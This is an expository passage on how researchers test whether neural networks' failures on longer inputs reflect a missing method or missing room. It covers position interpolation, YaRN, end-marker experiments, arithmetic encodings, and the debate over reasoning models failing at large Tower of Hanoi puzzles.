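Much of the evidence on length comes from experiments that change more than the part that breaks. Some researchers train a failed network further on longer examples, which changes its rules, although the amount of training it needs can still be informative. Others train a new network with a better design. If the new network succeeds, that is evidence about the design, because it has none of the failed network's weights. Researchers describe all of these as ways to improve length generalization, which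 makes them easy to confuse.

### Stretching the position scale

*Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) tested LLaMA, a family of language models with rotary encoding that Meta trained on inputs of at most 2,048 tokens. The paper's main measure was perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 7 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. On a collection of books, the smallest LLaMA had a perplexity of 7.20 with 2,048 tokens of context. With 4,096 tokens, its perplexity rose above 1,000, about as bad as an untrained network's.

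This is surprising because a rotary score depends only on the distance between two tokens. Chen and colleagues note that the model could not answer a question at position 3,000 even when the relevant passage was at position 2,900, although its training had included distances of 100 tokens throughout. But the question also attends to tokens 2,500 places back, a distance absent from training. The position part of the score is a sum of cosines, and training controls its value only at distances below 2,048. When Chen and colleagues fitted such sums to random values between −1 and 1 inside that range, the sums could exceed 8,000 outside it. One score that large takes all the attention, so the passage 100 places back gets none, even though its own score is unchanged.

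Their remedy, position interpolation, squeezes the new positions into the old range. If $L$ is the training length and $L'$ the new one, the token at position $m$ gets the angles for position

$$m \cdot \frac{L}{L'}$$

With a new length of 8,192, the token at position 6,000 gets the angles for position 1,500, and the next token gets the angles for position 1,500.25. The rotary formula accepts fractional positions. The change adds no weights and keeps every distance within the trained range.

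With the weights frozen, perplexity on the books was 16.10 at 8,192 tokens and 112.13 at 16,384. Both are much better than 1,000 but worse than the original model's 7.20 on short inputs. After 200 steps of further training the scores were 7.12 and 7.05, and after 1,000 steps they were 6.95 and 6.83, all better than the original. So position interpolation did not pass the added-memory test on its own, but it came close enough that a very short period of training was sufficient.

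The frozen model probably performed worse because squeezing the positions also shrinks the short distances. The fastest rotary arrow turns by one radian per token, so neighbouring tokens are 57 degrees apart. Squeezing the positions to fit an input sixteen times longer reduces this to 3.6 degrees, and the model can hardly distinguish the order of adjacent words. Even after further training, LLaMA stretched to 32,768 tokens fell from 76.1 to 64.7 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Chen and colleagues suggest that these questions require close attention to word order.

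Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, therefore stretched only the arrows that need it. In the smallest LLaMA, the slowest arrow turns only about 14 degrees over the training length of 2,048 tokens. Without stretching, it would turn 217 degrees by position 32,768, far beyond the angles seen in training. The fastest arrow turns more than 300 times by position 2,048, so longer inputs give it no new angles. YaRN leaves an arrow alone if it makes more than 32 turns within the training length, stretches it fully if it makes less than one, and stretches it partly in between.

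YaRN also counteracts the thinning of attention described in the previous section by multiplying every score by a constant, which is about 1.63 for an input sixteen times longer. At that length, a lead must grow by about 2.8 points to keep the same share of attention. Multiplying by 1.63 adds 3.2 points to a lead of 5, which is slightly more than enough, but only 2.5 points to a lead of 4, which is a little short. Peng and colleagues found their formula for the constant by looking for the lowest perplexity on four sizes of LLaMA without further training.

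These are the perplexities of the smallest LLaMA on ten long mathematical documents. The original model scored 4.05 with 2,048 tokens of context.

| Context length | Position interpolation | YaRN |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096, weights frozen | 3.90 | 3.67 |
| 8,192, weights frozen | 6.18 | 3.65 |
| 16,384, weights frozen | over 10 | 3.33 |
| 32,768, weights frozen | over 100 | 3.45 |
| 32,768, after 400 steps of training | 3.57 | 2.77 |

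A model that could only use the last 2,048 tokens would stay near 4.05 however much text it received. YaRN's scores are lower, which suggests that the frozen model used text from further back than it could in training. By this measure, it passes the added-memory test.

YaRN gives the network room for longer inputs but little instruction in how to process them. It consists of a stretching factor, two cut-offs and a constant for sharpening attention, all of which are the same for every text. None of them contains anything about English or mathematics, and their number does not grow with the length of the input. The operator in the second section contributed much more when he split numbers into groups and carried between them.

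A stronger reservation is that perplexity is a weak test of long-range ability, since a model can often guess the next word from the last few sentences. Peng and colleagues doubted that it shows whether a model attends to every token. They also gave models with some further training a passkey test, which hides a random five-digit number in a long stretch of filler and asks for it at the end. A version of Llama 2 trained for 400 further steps, then another 200 with a larger stretching factor, found the number 99.4% of the time at lengths up to 128,000 tokens, although its further training had used inputs of at most 64,000.

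Repairs that leave the trained weights frozen have been much less successful for networks that learn a separate vector for each position. Singh and colleagues tried three on single attention heads trained to retrieve the token a fixed number of places back. They spread the trained vectors over the longer input by interpolation, reused the last trained vector, and rescaled the position numbers. Accuracy stayed at chance each time. But squeezing 48 tokens into 16 trained positions gives neighbouring tokens nearly the same vector, which would cause errors even in a head that had a rule for looking one place back. So although a successful repair on frozen weights is good evidence that the rest of the network works, a failure may only mean that the repair was poor.

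A model without a position encoding can fail in a similar way, because it forms its own position signals. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) reports that these signals take unfamiliar values beyond the training length and make attention collapse. The proposed repair, which needs no training, replaces them at a single early layer with values interpolated from inside the trained range.

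### Blocking the end marker

A network that generates its output one token at a time stops by producing an end marker, and on long problems it tends to produce the marker too early. A simple experiment is to block the marker while keeping the weights frozen. If the network then writes the rest of the answer correctly, only its stopping rule had failed.

Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, found that the damage can go deeper. They trained LSTMs on strings of nested brackets of two kinds. Some networks saw an end marker after every training string and others never saw one. At test time, the score depended only on whether a network strongly preferred the right closing bracket to the wrong one, so a bad decision about stopping could not lower it directly. All the networks were perfect at the training lengths, but on strings about ten times longer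 their median scores were:

| Greatest depth | Training lengths | Test lengths | Trained with end marker | Trained without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88–116 | 950–1,050 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 184–228 | 1,840–2,280 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 328–396 | 3,280–3,960 | 0.68 | 0.96 |

The depth of nesting had a fixed limit, so the longer strings did not require more memory. Newman and colleagues found that the networks' internal states formed clusters, one for each set of open brackets. In networks trained with the end marker, the state also drifted from one side of its cluster to the other as the string went on, presumably because the network had to track how close the end was. On longer strings, the states moved past the edge of the clusters, and the network began to mix up its brackets.

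Their second task, SCAN, translates instructions such as "walk left twice" into sequences of actions. Here they did block the end marker at test time, by setting its probability to zero, and then cut each output at the best possible place. Networks trained with the marker still did up to 40% worse than networks trained without it. Once the marker had become the most likely choice, the network's internal state stopped changing, so it produced nothing useful when forced to continue. The advantage of training without the marker was less consistent in translation from German to English.

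The stopping rule can be separate from the rest of the method, though. Newman and colleagues added a simple classifier that read the bracket networks' states and judged at each point whether the string could end there. For networks trained without the marker, the classifier was right 92% to 100% of the time on the long strings, so those networks were still keeping track of their brackets.

SCAN also shows how a gap in the training data can look like a limit on length. In the standard version, training outputs have at most 22 actions and test outputs have more. The instruction "walk around left thrice" takes 24 actions, so no instruction of this type occurs in training, yet this type makes up about 80% of the test. A network that failed on these instructions might have had trouble with the long output, or it might never have learned to combine "around" with "thrice". Newman and colleagues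 added other splits of the data to address this.

### How few longer examples are enough?

If a network that fails on longer inputs needs only a little more training to handle them, it may have already learned most of what they require. We can measure this by comparing it with a new network trained from random weights on the same long examples. The relearning saving is how much less training the first network needs than the new one. Morrison's proposal to judge a network's algorithm by how quickly the network learns related tasks rests on a similar idea.

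Chen and colleagues also trained the LLaMA models on longer inputs without rescaling the positions. After more than 10,000 steps, the distance over which the model could find a passkey had grown only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens. With rescaled positions, 200 steps were enough for every length they tried, up to 32,768 tokens. (They counted a distance as usable if the model succeeded at least one time in five, which is lenient.) Both methods started from the same weights, so progress without rescaling was slow because training repairs the position signal poorly, not because the model lacked the knowledge. A small saving in training can therefore mean either that the network has little to build on or that one broken part is hard to repair by training.

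Jelassi, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2023) found in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* that transformers with relative position encodings could add 15-digit numbers after training only on 5-digit ones. The same approach failed for multiplication. They then added 10 to 50 long examples to the training set, which they called priming, and models otherwise trained only on multiplying 5-digit numbers by 3-digit ones could multiply 35-digit numbers by 3-digit ones.

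There are about $8 \times 10^{37}$ such products, so 50 examples cannot have taught the network the answers. They must have taught it something much smaller, such as how to line up digits in a long number. But the long examples were in the training set with the short ones, so the network may have learned a different method from the one it would have learned without them. To measure any saving in training, one would have to add the long examples after a network had already learned the short products and failed on the long ones. Jelassi and colleagues also report priming models for different lengths. If each new length needs its own examples, priming is closer to installing extra column-adders in the circuit than to giving the program more cells.

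The number of long examples needed for priming grew with the logarithm of the size of the training set, so each tenfold increase in short examples raised the number of long ones needed by a fixed amount.

A network can also generate its own longer training examples. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), an ordinary transformer first learns short problems, then answers slightly longer ones and trains on its own answers. After many rounds, it could solve far longer problems in arithmetic, string manipulation and mazes. Doubtful answers are filtered out by checking their length and taking a majority vote. If three voters were each right 90% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right 97% of the time. If they shared a mistake, the wrong answer would pass the vote and the model would train on it in the next round.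 The researchers call the resulting collapse an error avalanche.

Nobody gives such a network the answers to long sums, so this method comes closer to Miller and Chomsky's "without additional instruction" than ordinary further training does. It would not work for a lookup table, whose entry for the next length is blank. The first round can succeed only if the network already gets a good share of slightly longer problems right. However, the network's weights change in every round, and people choose the schedule and the filter. The experiment shows that the network can extend its own method a little at a time, which the adding circuit cannot do, though the adding program does more when it gets more cells.

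### Better encodings and new networks

The highest scores on long sums come from new networks with encodings that suit the task. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) compared five designs on reasoning and mathematical tasks. Transformers with no explicit position encoding did best, and three common encodings (ALiBi, rotary and absolute) did poorly on longer inputs. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) trained on inputs of at most 40 symbols and tested on lengths from 41 to 500. Its method gives short inputs position numbers drawn from a much larger range, so the network sees large ones during training. The method did significantly better than earlier encodings and ran about seven times as many training steps per second as training directly on inputs of up to 500 symbols.

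For addition, *Position Coupling* (2024) goes further and builds place value into the positions, giving the same position number to digits in the same column. In 478 + 356 = 834, the 8, the 6 and the final 4 share one number, the 7, the 5 and the 3 share another, and the 4, the 3 and the 8 share a third. Transformers trained this way on numbers of up to 30 digits added numbers of up to 200 digits almost perfectly. The paper also includes a proof that a transformer with one layer and two heads can add numbers whose length grows exponentially with the size of its vectors.

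*Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) introduced Abacus embeddings, which number the digits within each number, so that a digit's position again reflects its place value. Separate models were trained on numbers of up to 10, 20, 30 and 40 digits and tested on every combination of lengths up to 100 digits, averaging three models each time. Accuracy carried over when both numbers in a sum were longer than those in training. Adding many numbers and multiplying two long ones are harder. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (Cho and Cha, 2024) reached about two to three times the training length on both tasks, using several levels of coupled positions and intermediate steps written in the output.

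These results show that a transformer can learn a column rule from short sums and reuse it on far longer ones. But we can infer little from them about what an ordinary transformer has learned when it fails at 31 digits. A network trained with coupled positions starts from random weights and may learn a different method. The encoding also indicates which digits go together, and misaligned digits were among the most common errors that Bie and colleagues found in large models. A network that succeeds with this help might never have learned the alignment without it. The proof about one layer and two heads has the same limitation, because it shows that suitable weights exist but not that any particular training run finds them.

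One could test the failed network more directly by giving it the better encoding and leaving its weights alone. This is difficult because the weights have adapted to the old position signals, so the network might fail with the new ones even if its column rule were sound. Ni (2026) concludes in the survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* that changes such as Abacus embeddings, which work in models trained from scratch, often cannot be applied to existing large models. The same is true of choices about how to split numbers into tokens, which developers have to make before training. Ni finds that the most reliable ways to improve existing models are still to train them further on varied numerical examples and to help them during use, for example by having them write out their working.

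The 2023 and 2024 results on new encodings are now best read as evidence of what transformers can learn. They have not settled what today's large models learned from ordinary text, and Ni still lists failure at lengths beyond those seen in training among the four main ways such models go wrong with numbers.

### A small network repaired in stages

As the first section described, Shintani's very small transformer failed on sums it had learned when they were written with an extra zero, and only training on the longer format helped much. He also tried simplified versions of position coupling, digit-aware positions like those of Abacus, and a third encoding that builds in the symmetry of addition. With each of them, the model got fewer than one in a thousand of the reformatted sums right, although two of them raised the share of correct characters from 20% to about 35%.

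This does not contradict the 200-digit result, because those networks trained on many lengths up to 30 digits, whereas the networks using Shintani's encodings trained on only one format. Shintani's result suggests that an encoding needs some variety in the training data before the network will use it as intended.

The next fault was in the hundreds digit. The largest sum in training was 99 + 99 = 198, so a network could get this digit right on every training sum by writing 1 when the tens column produced a carry and 0 otherwise. Shintani's network appeared to do this. The hundreds digit of 241 + 320 should be 5, but this rule gives 0. This is a real case of the situation Kripke imagined, in which a rule fits every past sum but differs from addition on new ones.

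Shintani tested whether the network favoured the marker by comparing its scores for the true digit and for the digit the marker rule would produce. On one set of test sums, the marker's digit scored 288 points higher on average. After extra training on examples aimed at the hundreds digit, the true digit scored 110 points higher. After the same number of extra examples of the old kind, the marker's digit still scored 336 points higher, so the improvement came from the content of the examples rather than the amount of training.

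The network's answers were often still wrong when the hundreds digit was right. On sums without a carry into the hundreds, it now got the top two digits right 69% of the time, but in those cases it got both remaining digits right only 5% of the time. Shintani then compared several kinds of further examples. Those about the upper digits alone barely helped, those about the lower digits alone helped somewhat, and those that taught the lower digits together with the correct upper ones helped most. The network seems to have had trouble combining the parts of an answer, even when it could produce each part.

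In 95% to 97% of the remaining errors where the top two digits were right, only the tens digit was wrong. That digit tended to be too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it did. Examples aimed at this pattern reduced the errors but did not remove them. The table gives the share of fully correct answers on the hardest sums, those with a carry into the thousands, such as 782 + 289 = 1071.

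| Extra examples aimed at | Layers | Same amount of other examples | Targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hundreds digit | 1 | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Lower digits with the right upper digits | 1 | 39.0% | 58.5% |
| Lower digits with the right upper digits | 2 | 45.8% | 71.6% |
| The tens digit | 2 | 66.4% | 82.2% |

The rows come from different stages and two sizes of network, so only the comparisons within each row are strict.

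Each of these repairs was additional training data, and Shintani never froze the weights and improved a part around them to see what the network could then do. By Miller and Chomsky's test, the network needed instruction at each stage. A person who knew the column rule would have needed at most a brief explanation of the new format. The network had learned something narrower that matched addition on its training sums.

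The final scores also do not show that the network had learned addition by the end. It still got about 18% of the hardest three-digit sums wrong, and it cannot take a four-digit sum because its inputs have room for 13 characters and the sum would need 16. The account of its hundreds digit is based on its answers, scores and attention, not on a full analysis of its weights. A single low score on longer sums can result from several separate faults, and repairing the first may only reveal the next.

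### A model that fails at the sixth digit

Suppose a transformer adds numbers of up to five digits with 99% accuracy and gets almost no six-digit sums right. A researcher who has its weights can start by examining its wrong answers. The sum 604,512 + 731,264 is 1,335,776, which has seven digits, while the answers in training never had more than six. If the model writes 133577 and stops, she can block the end marker and see whether it adds the final 6. If it does this for other sums too, it had the whole answer available and only stopped too soon.

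If the digits themselves are wrong, she can test the format separately from number size by asking for 012345 + 054321. These are five-digit numbers with a leading zero, so a failure here points to the layout. She can then rescale the position signal, with the weights still frozen, and try real six-digit sums. Success would make this case like LLaMA with YaRN, where the method was sound and the positions were at fault. Failure would leave the question open, since she may have chosen the wrong repair.

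She should also try 200,000 + 300,000. If the training answers all had six places, the first place was always 0 or 1. A model that treats it as a carry marker would write 000000 here, because nothing carries. That would show the model had learned the wrong rule for that place, which no amount of room would correct.

Only then does further training help to decide. She gives the model fifty six-digit sums, which is a negligible fraction of the 810 billion possible ones, and gives the same fifty to a new network as a control. She then tests the model on seven, ten and twenty digits without any more examples. What she finds can point in several directions:

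| Result | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Blocking the end marker gives complete, correct answers | A general method with a faulty stopping rule |
| Rescaled positions give correct answers at six digits and beyond, with frozen weights | A general method with a faulty position signal |
| Fifty examples restore accuracy at six digits and also at twenty | A method that was general except for one small part |
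| Fifty examples restore accuracy at six digits, and seven digits need fifty more | The right column rule, which someone has to extend each time, as in the circuit |
| The model needs as many six-digit examples as a new network | A device for five-digit sums, or a fault that training cannot easily reach |
| The first digit of the answer is always 0 or 1 | A rule that only matched addition on the training sums |

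Several of these can be true of one model. For example, it might add the first five columns by a rule that works at any position but treat the sixth as a carry marker. A single conclusion about the whole model would then be wrong about one of the two parts.

She could also train a new transformer with coupled positions on the same five-digit sums. If it could then add thirty-digit numbers, she would know that the five-digit sums contained enough information for a suitable design to learn addition, but she would have learned nothing about the method inside the model that failed.

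## Are language models' failures on long problems a lack of method or a lack of room?

A researcher who has a network's weights can block its end marker or rescale its positions and see what changes. Outsiders can't do this to most commercial language models, so they have to argue from what the models write. The best-known dispute of this kind began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer, and reported that the models solved small puzzles but failed almost every attempt at larger versions of the same puzzles. Critics answered that the models had the method but not the room to write down the solution.

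### Four puzzles that grow

Each puzzle has a size $n$ that an experimenter can raise without changing the rules.

- In Tower of Hanoi, $n$ discs of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disc at a time, never puts a larger disc on a smaller one, and has to bring the whole stack to the third peg.
- In Checker Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers stand in a row on either side of a gap. They swap sides by sliding into the gap or jumping over one checker of the other colour, and they can't move backwards.
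- In River Crossing, $n$ actors and their $n$ agents share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of $n$ blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

The number of moves grows fastest in Tower of Hanoi. To free the largest disc, the player has to move the other $n-1$ discs, and then has to move them all again to put them back on top of it. Each added disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, for a total of $2^n - 1$. Five discs take 31 moves and ten take 1,023. Checker Jumping takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves with $n$ checkers of each colour.

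The team tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings. They also tested Claude without its written working and DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model that shares its base with R1. Each model had 25 attempts at each size, and most had a limit of 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and any illegal move failed the attempt.

On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better at medium sizes, and beyond that the accuracy of both fell to near zero. The reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight discs in Tower of Hanoi, four checkers a side in Checker Jumping, and three pairs in River Crossing. Collapse did not depend only on solution length. The models got more than half of their attempts right on Hanoi puzzles that needed about 100 moves, but consistently failed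 River Crossing puzzles that needed 11. A shortage of room would have affected the longer solutions first. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web has few worked examples of River Crossing.

When the prompt also included a complete solving procedure, so that a model only had to carry it out, scores did not improve and the collapse came at about the same problem size. This test is roughly the reverse of the added-memory test, since it supplies instruction and leaves memory unchanged. The procedure should have helped if the models had lacked only the rule, so the result suggests that their trouble lay in applying it.

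The procedures were also harder to follow than "only carry it out" implies. The one for Tower of Hanoi calls itself, so whoever follows it has to remember up to $n$ unfinished calls, much as a listener has to remember unfinished clauses. The one for Checker Jumping tries each possible move in turn and backs out of dead ends, rather than giving the moves.

### Was there room for the answer?

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, estimated that a model needs about ten tokens to write one Hanoi move. The full list then takes this much:

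| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

A limit of 64,000 tokens is too small for the full solution with 13 discs or more, and Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the sizes above 12. But the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs, where the list of moves takes up about 4% of the limit. Lawsen concedes this but argues that the models cut their answers short before they had to. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". An answer cut short for that reason should be correct up to the point where it stops, but many contained errors. The simulator typically found the first wrong move after about 40 or 50 moves with eight discs, and after about 100 with ten.

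Lawsen's other, stronger objection was that the original test included River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat, and counted them as failures. Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles but pointed out that the models had already failed at three pairs.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable river-crossing puzzles, with up to 100 pairs of actors and agents. The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and four seats in the boat, but had great trouble with four or five pairs and three seats. With four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back. Repeating this moves 100 pairs in 197 crossings without ever separating an actor from their agent. This loop is impossible with three seats, so a puzzle with five pairs and three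 seats takes more thought than one with 100 pairs and four seats.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a Lua function that prints the solution for 15 discs, instead of listing the moves. They were nearly always right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, although there were too few trials for reliable figures. A textbook program for Tower of Hanoi is the same for 15 discs as for three, so a model could pass by reproducing one memorized program. The test does show that the models had the rule in written form. This fits the finding that giving them the rule made no difference, since they didn't need it. The two sides disagree about whether carrying out the rule is part of the ability in question. Most teachers would not say that someone can multiply if she can recite the rules of long multiplication but gets most long products wrong, although she does know something about multiplication.

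Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also tested whether long answers caused the failures. They asked for only the next few moves from the current position, then repeated the request from each new position. Gemini 2.5 Pro still began to fail at around eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four discs. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. Output limits therefore explain only part of the failure.

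### A million moves, one at a time

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not write out long reasoning, and gave it no tools. In each call, they gave the model a strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model had to return one move and the resulting position, both of which went into the next prompt.

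A player can find each move in Tower of Hanoi with a well-known rule, knowing only where the discs are and whether the last move was of the smallest disc. With an even number of discs, every other move takes the smallest disc one peg along, from the first to the second, the second to the third, or the third back to the first. In between, the player makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disc where it is. For 20 discs, the player needs to store only about 33 bits, but the full solution runs to more than a million moves, so the puzzle requires little memory and a great deal of accuracy.

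Even one wrong answer in a thousand would make a million correct moves in a row practically impossible. Meyerson and colleagues therefore asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was $k$ votes ahead of any other. If each vote is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and there is only one wrong alternative, the right move wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

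For $p$ = 99.9%, the chance of a perfect solution with 20 discs is about 35% if $k$ = 2 and 99.9% if $k$ = 3. The actual run used $k$ = 3 and made no errors. Votes for the same step are not fully independent, because a model that gets confused once may get confused again at the same place. Discarding answers that were badly formatted or ran past 750 tokens reduced this problem, since about a tenth of the answers longer than 700 tokens were wrong.

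Voting helps only if the right answer is the most likely one. If the model gives the right move 40% of the time and the same wrong move 60% of the time, voting until one move leads by three picks the right move only 23% of the time. Voting can therefore distinguish a model that follows the right rule with occasional slips from one that follows a different rule.

With the position written out for the model, the error rate per move stayed about the same as Meyerson and colleagues added discs. A model that writes the whole solution in one go has to work out the position from its own list, by finding the last move of each disc. This suggests that losing track of the position causes much of the collapse. However, the comparison does not isolate that cause, because the successful system also had a different model, a different strategy and a vote. A better test would take a model that fails at eight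 discs and have it write the position after every move, with nothing else changed.

The million moves do not show that GPT-4.1 mini can solve Tower of Hanoi, because people supplied the strategy and an outside program called the model repeatedly, passed the position from one call to the next, counted the votes and stopped at the end. The model resembles the column rule in the adding circuit, and the program supplies the loop. Meyerson and colleagues intended this division because they wanted to measure how reliably a model executes a plan, separately from whether it can think of one.

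### Paper and calculators

Each token of written working gives a transformer another pass through its fixed number of layers and a place to keep a result. This helps a language model in the way pencil and paper help people with long sums, without changing its weights. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) therefore warn against concluding that a model lacks an ability because it fails with little written working. They also describe a model that can repeat its internal calculation before it answers. When it has to fill the gap in a sentence about buying larger jars because something was too big, it prefers "jars" after a few rounds and "glow sticks", the right answer, after more.

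More room for working helps only if the model uses it. Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models wrote more working as puzzles grew, up to about the size at which their accuracy collapsed, and then wrote less, although most had plenty of tokens left. A higher token limit would therefore probably not have let them solve much larger puzzles. On easy puzzles, the models often found the right solution early and then went on exploring wrong ones. Models learn how much working to write during training, and the experimenter's limit only sets a maximum.

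The Hanoi results come from 2025 models, and long arithmetic has since become much easier for language models. Bie and colleagues found that most of the 2025 models they tested made errors on sums of 20-digit numbers, even though they counted a response as correct if any number in it was right. *Sketchpad* (2026) compares models on 220 problems, including sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers of up to 20 digits. The strongest of ten existing models got 217 right, and a small model that writes its working step by step on a sketchpad got all 220.

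Testing a sample of problems cannot show that a method works for numbers of any length, so *Sketchpad* bases that claim on how the procedure is built. If each step depends on only a few symbols, there are finitely many cases, and someone can check them all, as with the 200 cases of the column rule. Whoever designs the page layout still supplies part of the method, for instance by deciding which digits are next to each other.

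Small differences in reliability add up over longer practical tasks. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) tested six recent models on long command-line tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 47% of its runs, and GLM-5.3-Flash, the weakest, passed 17%. Their average chances of completing one segment of a task were 0.88 and 0.74, which over six segments gives about 46% and 16%. This looks like a sound method with occasional slips, but slips can't explain every failure. Of the 90 tasks that all six models attempted, 29 were not passed by any of them. If every task had been equally hard, luck would explain at most about 13 of these. Some tasks must be harder than others, whether because they are longer or because they need something the models lack.

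Unlike paper, a calculator computes. When a language model uses a program to add, the ability to add belongs to the program. The model still has to recognize that the question calls for addition, copy the digits correctly and report the answer, and it can fail at any of these. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to test the model's own ability. They compare the model to a student taking an integration exam. The teacher already knows the answers and wants to find out whether the student understands the method.

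The answer also depends on whether we are assessing the model alone or the model with its harness. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides a language model that acts in the world into a model and a harness, the code that builds the model's prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of its state. A model and harness with a calculator can have a general procedure for addition even if the model alone does not. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists how to attribute results to the model or the harness among the field's open questions.

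An experimenter could test whether a model relies on its calculator or knows some of the addition procedure itself by planting a fault. Suppose the calculator is altered to give 1,292 for 1,204 + 87. If the model reports 1,292, its answer depended on the calculator. If it notices that 4 and 7 cannot give a final 2, it knows at least part of the rule for adding columns. A single correct answer with a working calculator would not distinguish these cases.

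### Probabilities, prompts and nested sentences

Hu and Levy (2023) place a model's competence in the probabilities it assigns to strings of words, not in its answers to questions about them. An example from Hu and Frank (2024), which Millière and Rathkopf discuss, uses the sentences "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". One can ask a model which is better English, or compare the probabilities it gives the two sentences. Comparing the probabilities often gave better results. Hu and Frank conclude that asking adds a demand, since the model has to make an explicit judgment about grammar as well as be sensitive to it.

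Probabilities are worth measuring because they place fewer demands on a model than its other outputs do, but they are still outputs. They can also make a model look better than it is. A device that stored common pairs of words would assign a higher probability to "child has" than to "child have" without any rule of agreement. "The rat that the cats chased has died" is more informative, because the verb has to agree with "rat", five words back, and the nearer noun, "cats", is plural.

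Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people did better than language models at matching subjects and verbs across embedded clauses. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, Lampinen (2023) noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen.

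The examples left the weights unchanged, and a few sentences could hardly teach a grammar, so the models already had much of what they needed. But examples are also instruction, as they were in Craun and Freedle's experiment with written aids. The best test would be sentences nested more deeply than any example in the prompt, because the model would have to continue a pattern instead of copying one. The re-test also shows that practice contributed to people's advantage in the first experiment.

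Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success "under ideal conditions". They hold that competence does not require a human method. A network that adds by an unfamiliar but general algorithm is competent at addition, whereas one that relies on a giant lookup table is not. They also describe a small transformer trained on modular addition that had formed a general circuit but still did badly on new sums, because stored answers interfered until later training removed them. So a network can fail even when it has the rule, and researchers recognized this case only by examining the network's internal workings.

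The definition doesn't specify the "ideal conditions", so a defender can choose ones under which the model counts as competent. If the conditions may include a calculator, every model that can use one counts as competent at arithmetic. Chomsky's critics made the same complaint when they called performance a "wastebasket".

### What would make the excuse checkable?

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, treat the question as an inference to the best explanation. If a student does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor should doubt that the student understands arithmetic, because memorized answers would explain the results better. But one failure doesn't show a lack of understanding if something else explains it equally well. Language models have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", for instance, because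 they receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry" instead of as letters.

The claim that models miscount letters because they read text in chunks is a good excuse because it can be tested. If it is right, a model should count correctly when the letters arrive one by one. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) found that models got worse at letter-sequence puzzles when the alphabet was in an unfamiliar order, and inferred that they lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the harder version requires counting positions, which models do badly without a tool. That reply can also be tested by giving the model a tool that only counts positions and seeing whether its score recovers.

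Attributing a failure to a performance limit is an empty excuse if nobody says which limit caused it, or if someone proposes a new limit each time the old one is removed. Whoever offers the excuse must name the limit before the test, and the experimenter must be able to lift it without teaching the system the method. They should also predict how far the system will then get and what kinds of error will remain. Millière and Rathkopf add that the cause of the failure should lie in parts of the system other than those that produce its successes. If the same parts cause both, the failure is part of the method.

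Grzankowski and colleagues point out that it is also difficult to decide how narrowly to describe the ability. A model that writes a correct program has the ability if it is described as "solving Tower of Hanoi", but may lack it if it is described as "carrying out a stated rule for as long as necessary". Failures at eight discs are evidence that the model lacks the second ability, but hardly evidence that it lacks the first. Two people can therefore agree on every result and still disagree about competence, unless they first say which ability they mean.

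The Tower of Hanoi results let us test the claim that models fail only because they slip occasionally. If every move has the same chance of going wrong, each extra disc doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its puzzles with eight discs. At a constant error rate, it would solve about 43% with seven discs, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten. Its success rate did collapse at nine discs, so a sudden collapse need not mean that the model lacks a method for larger puzzles.

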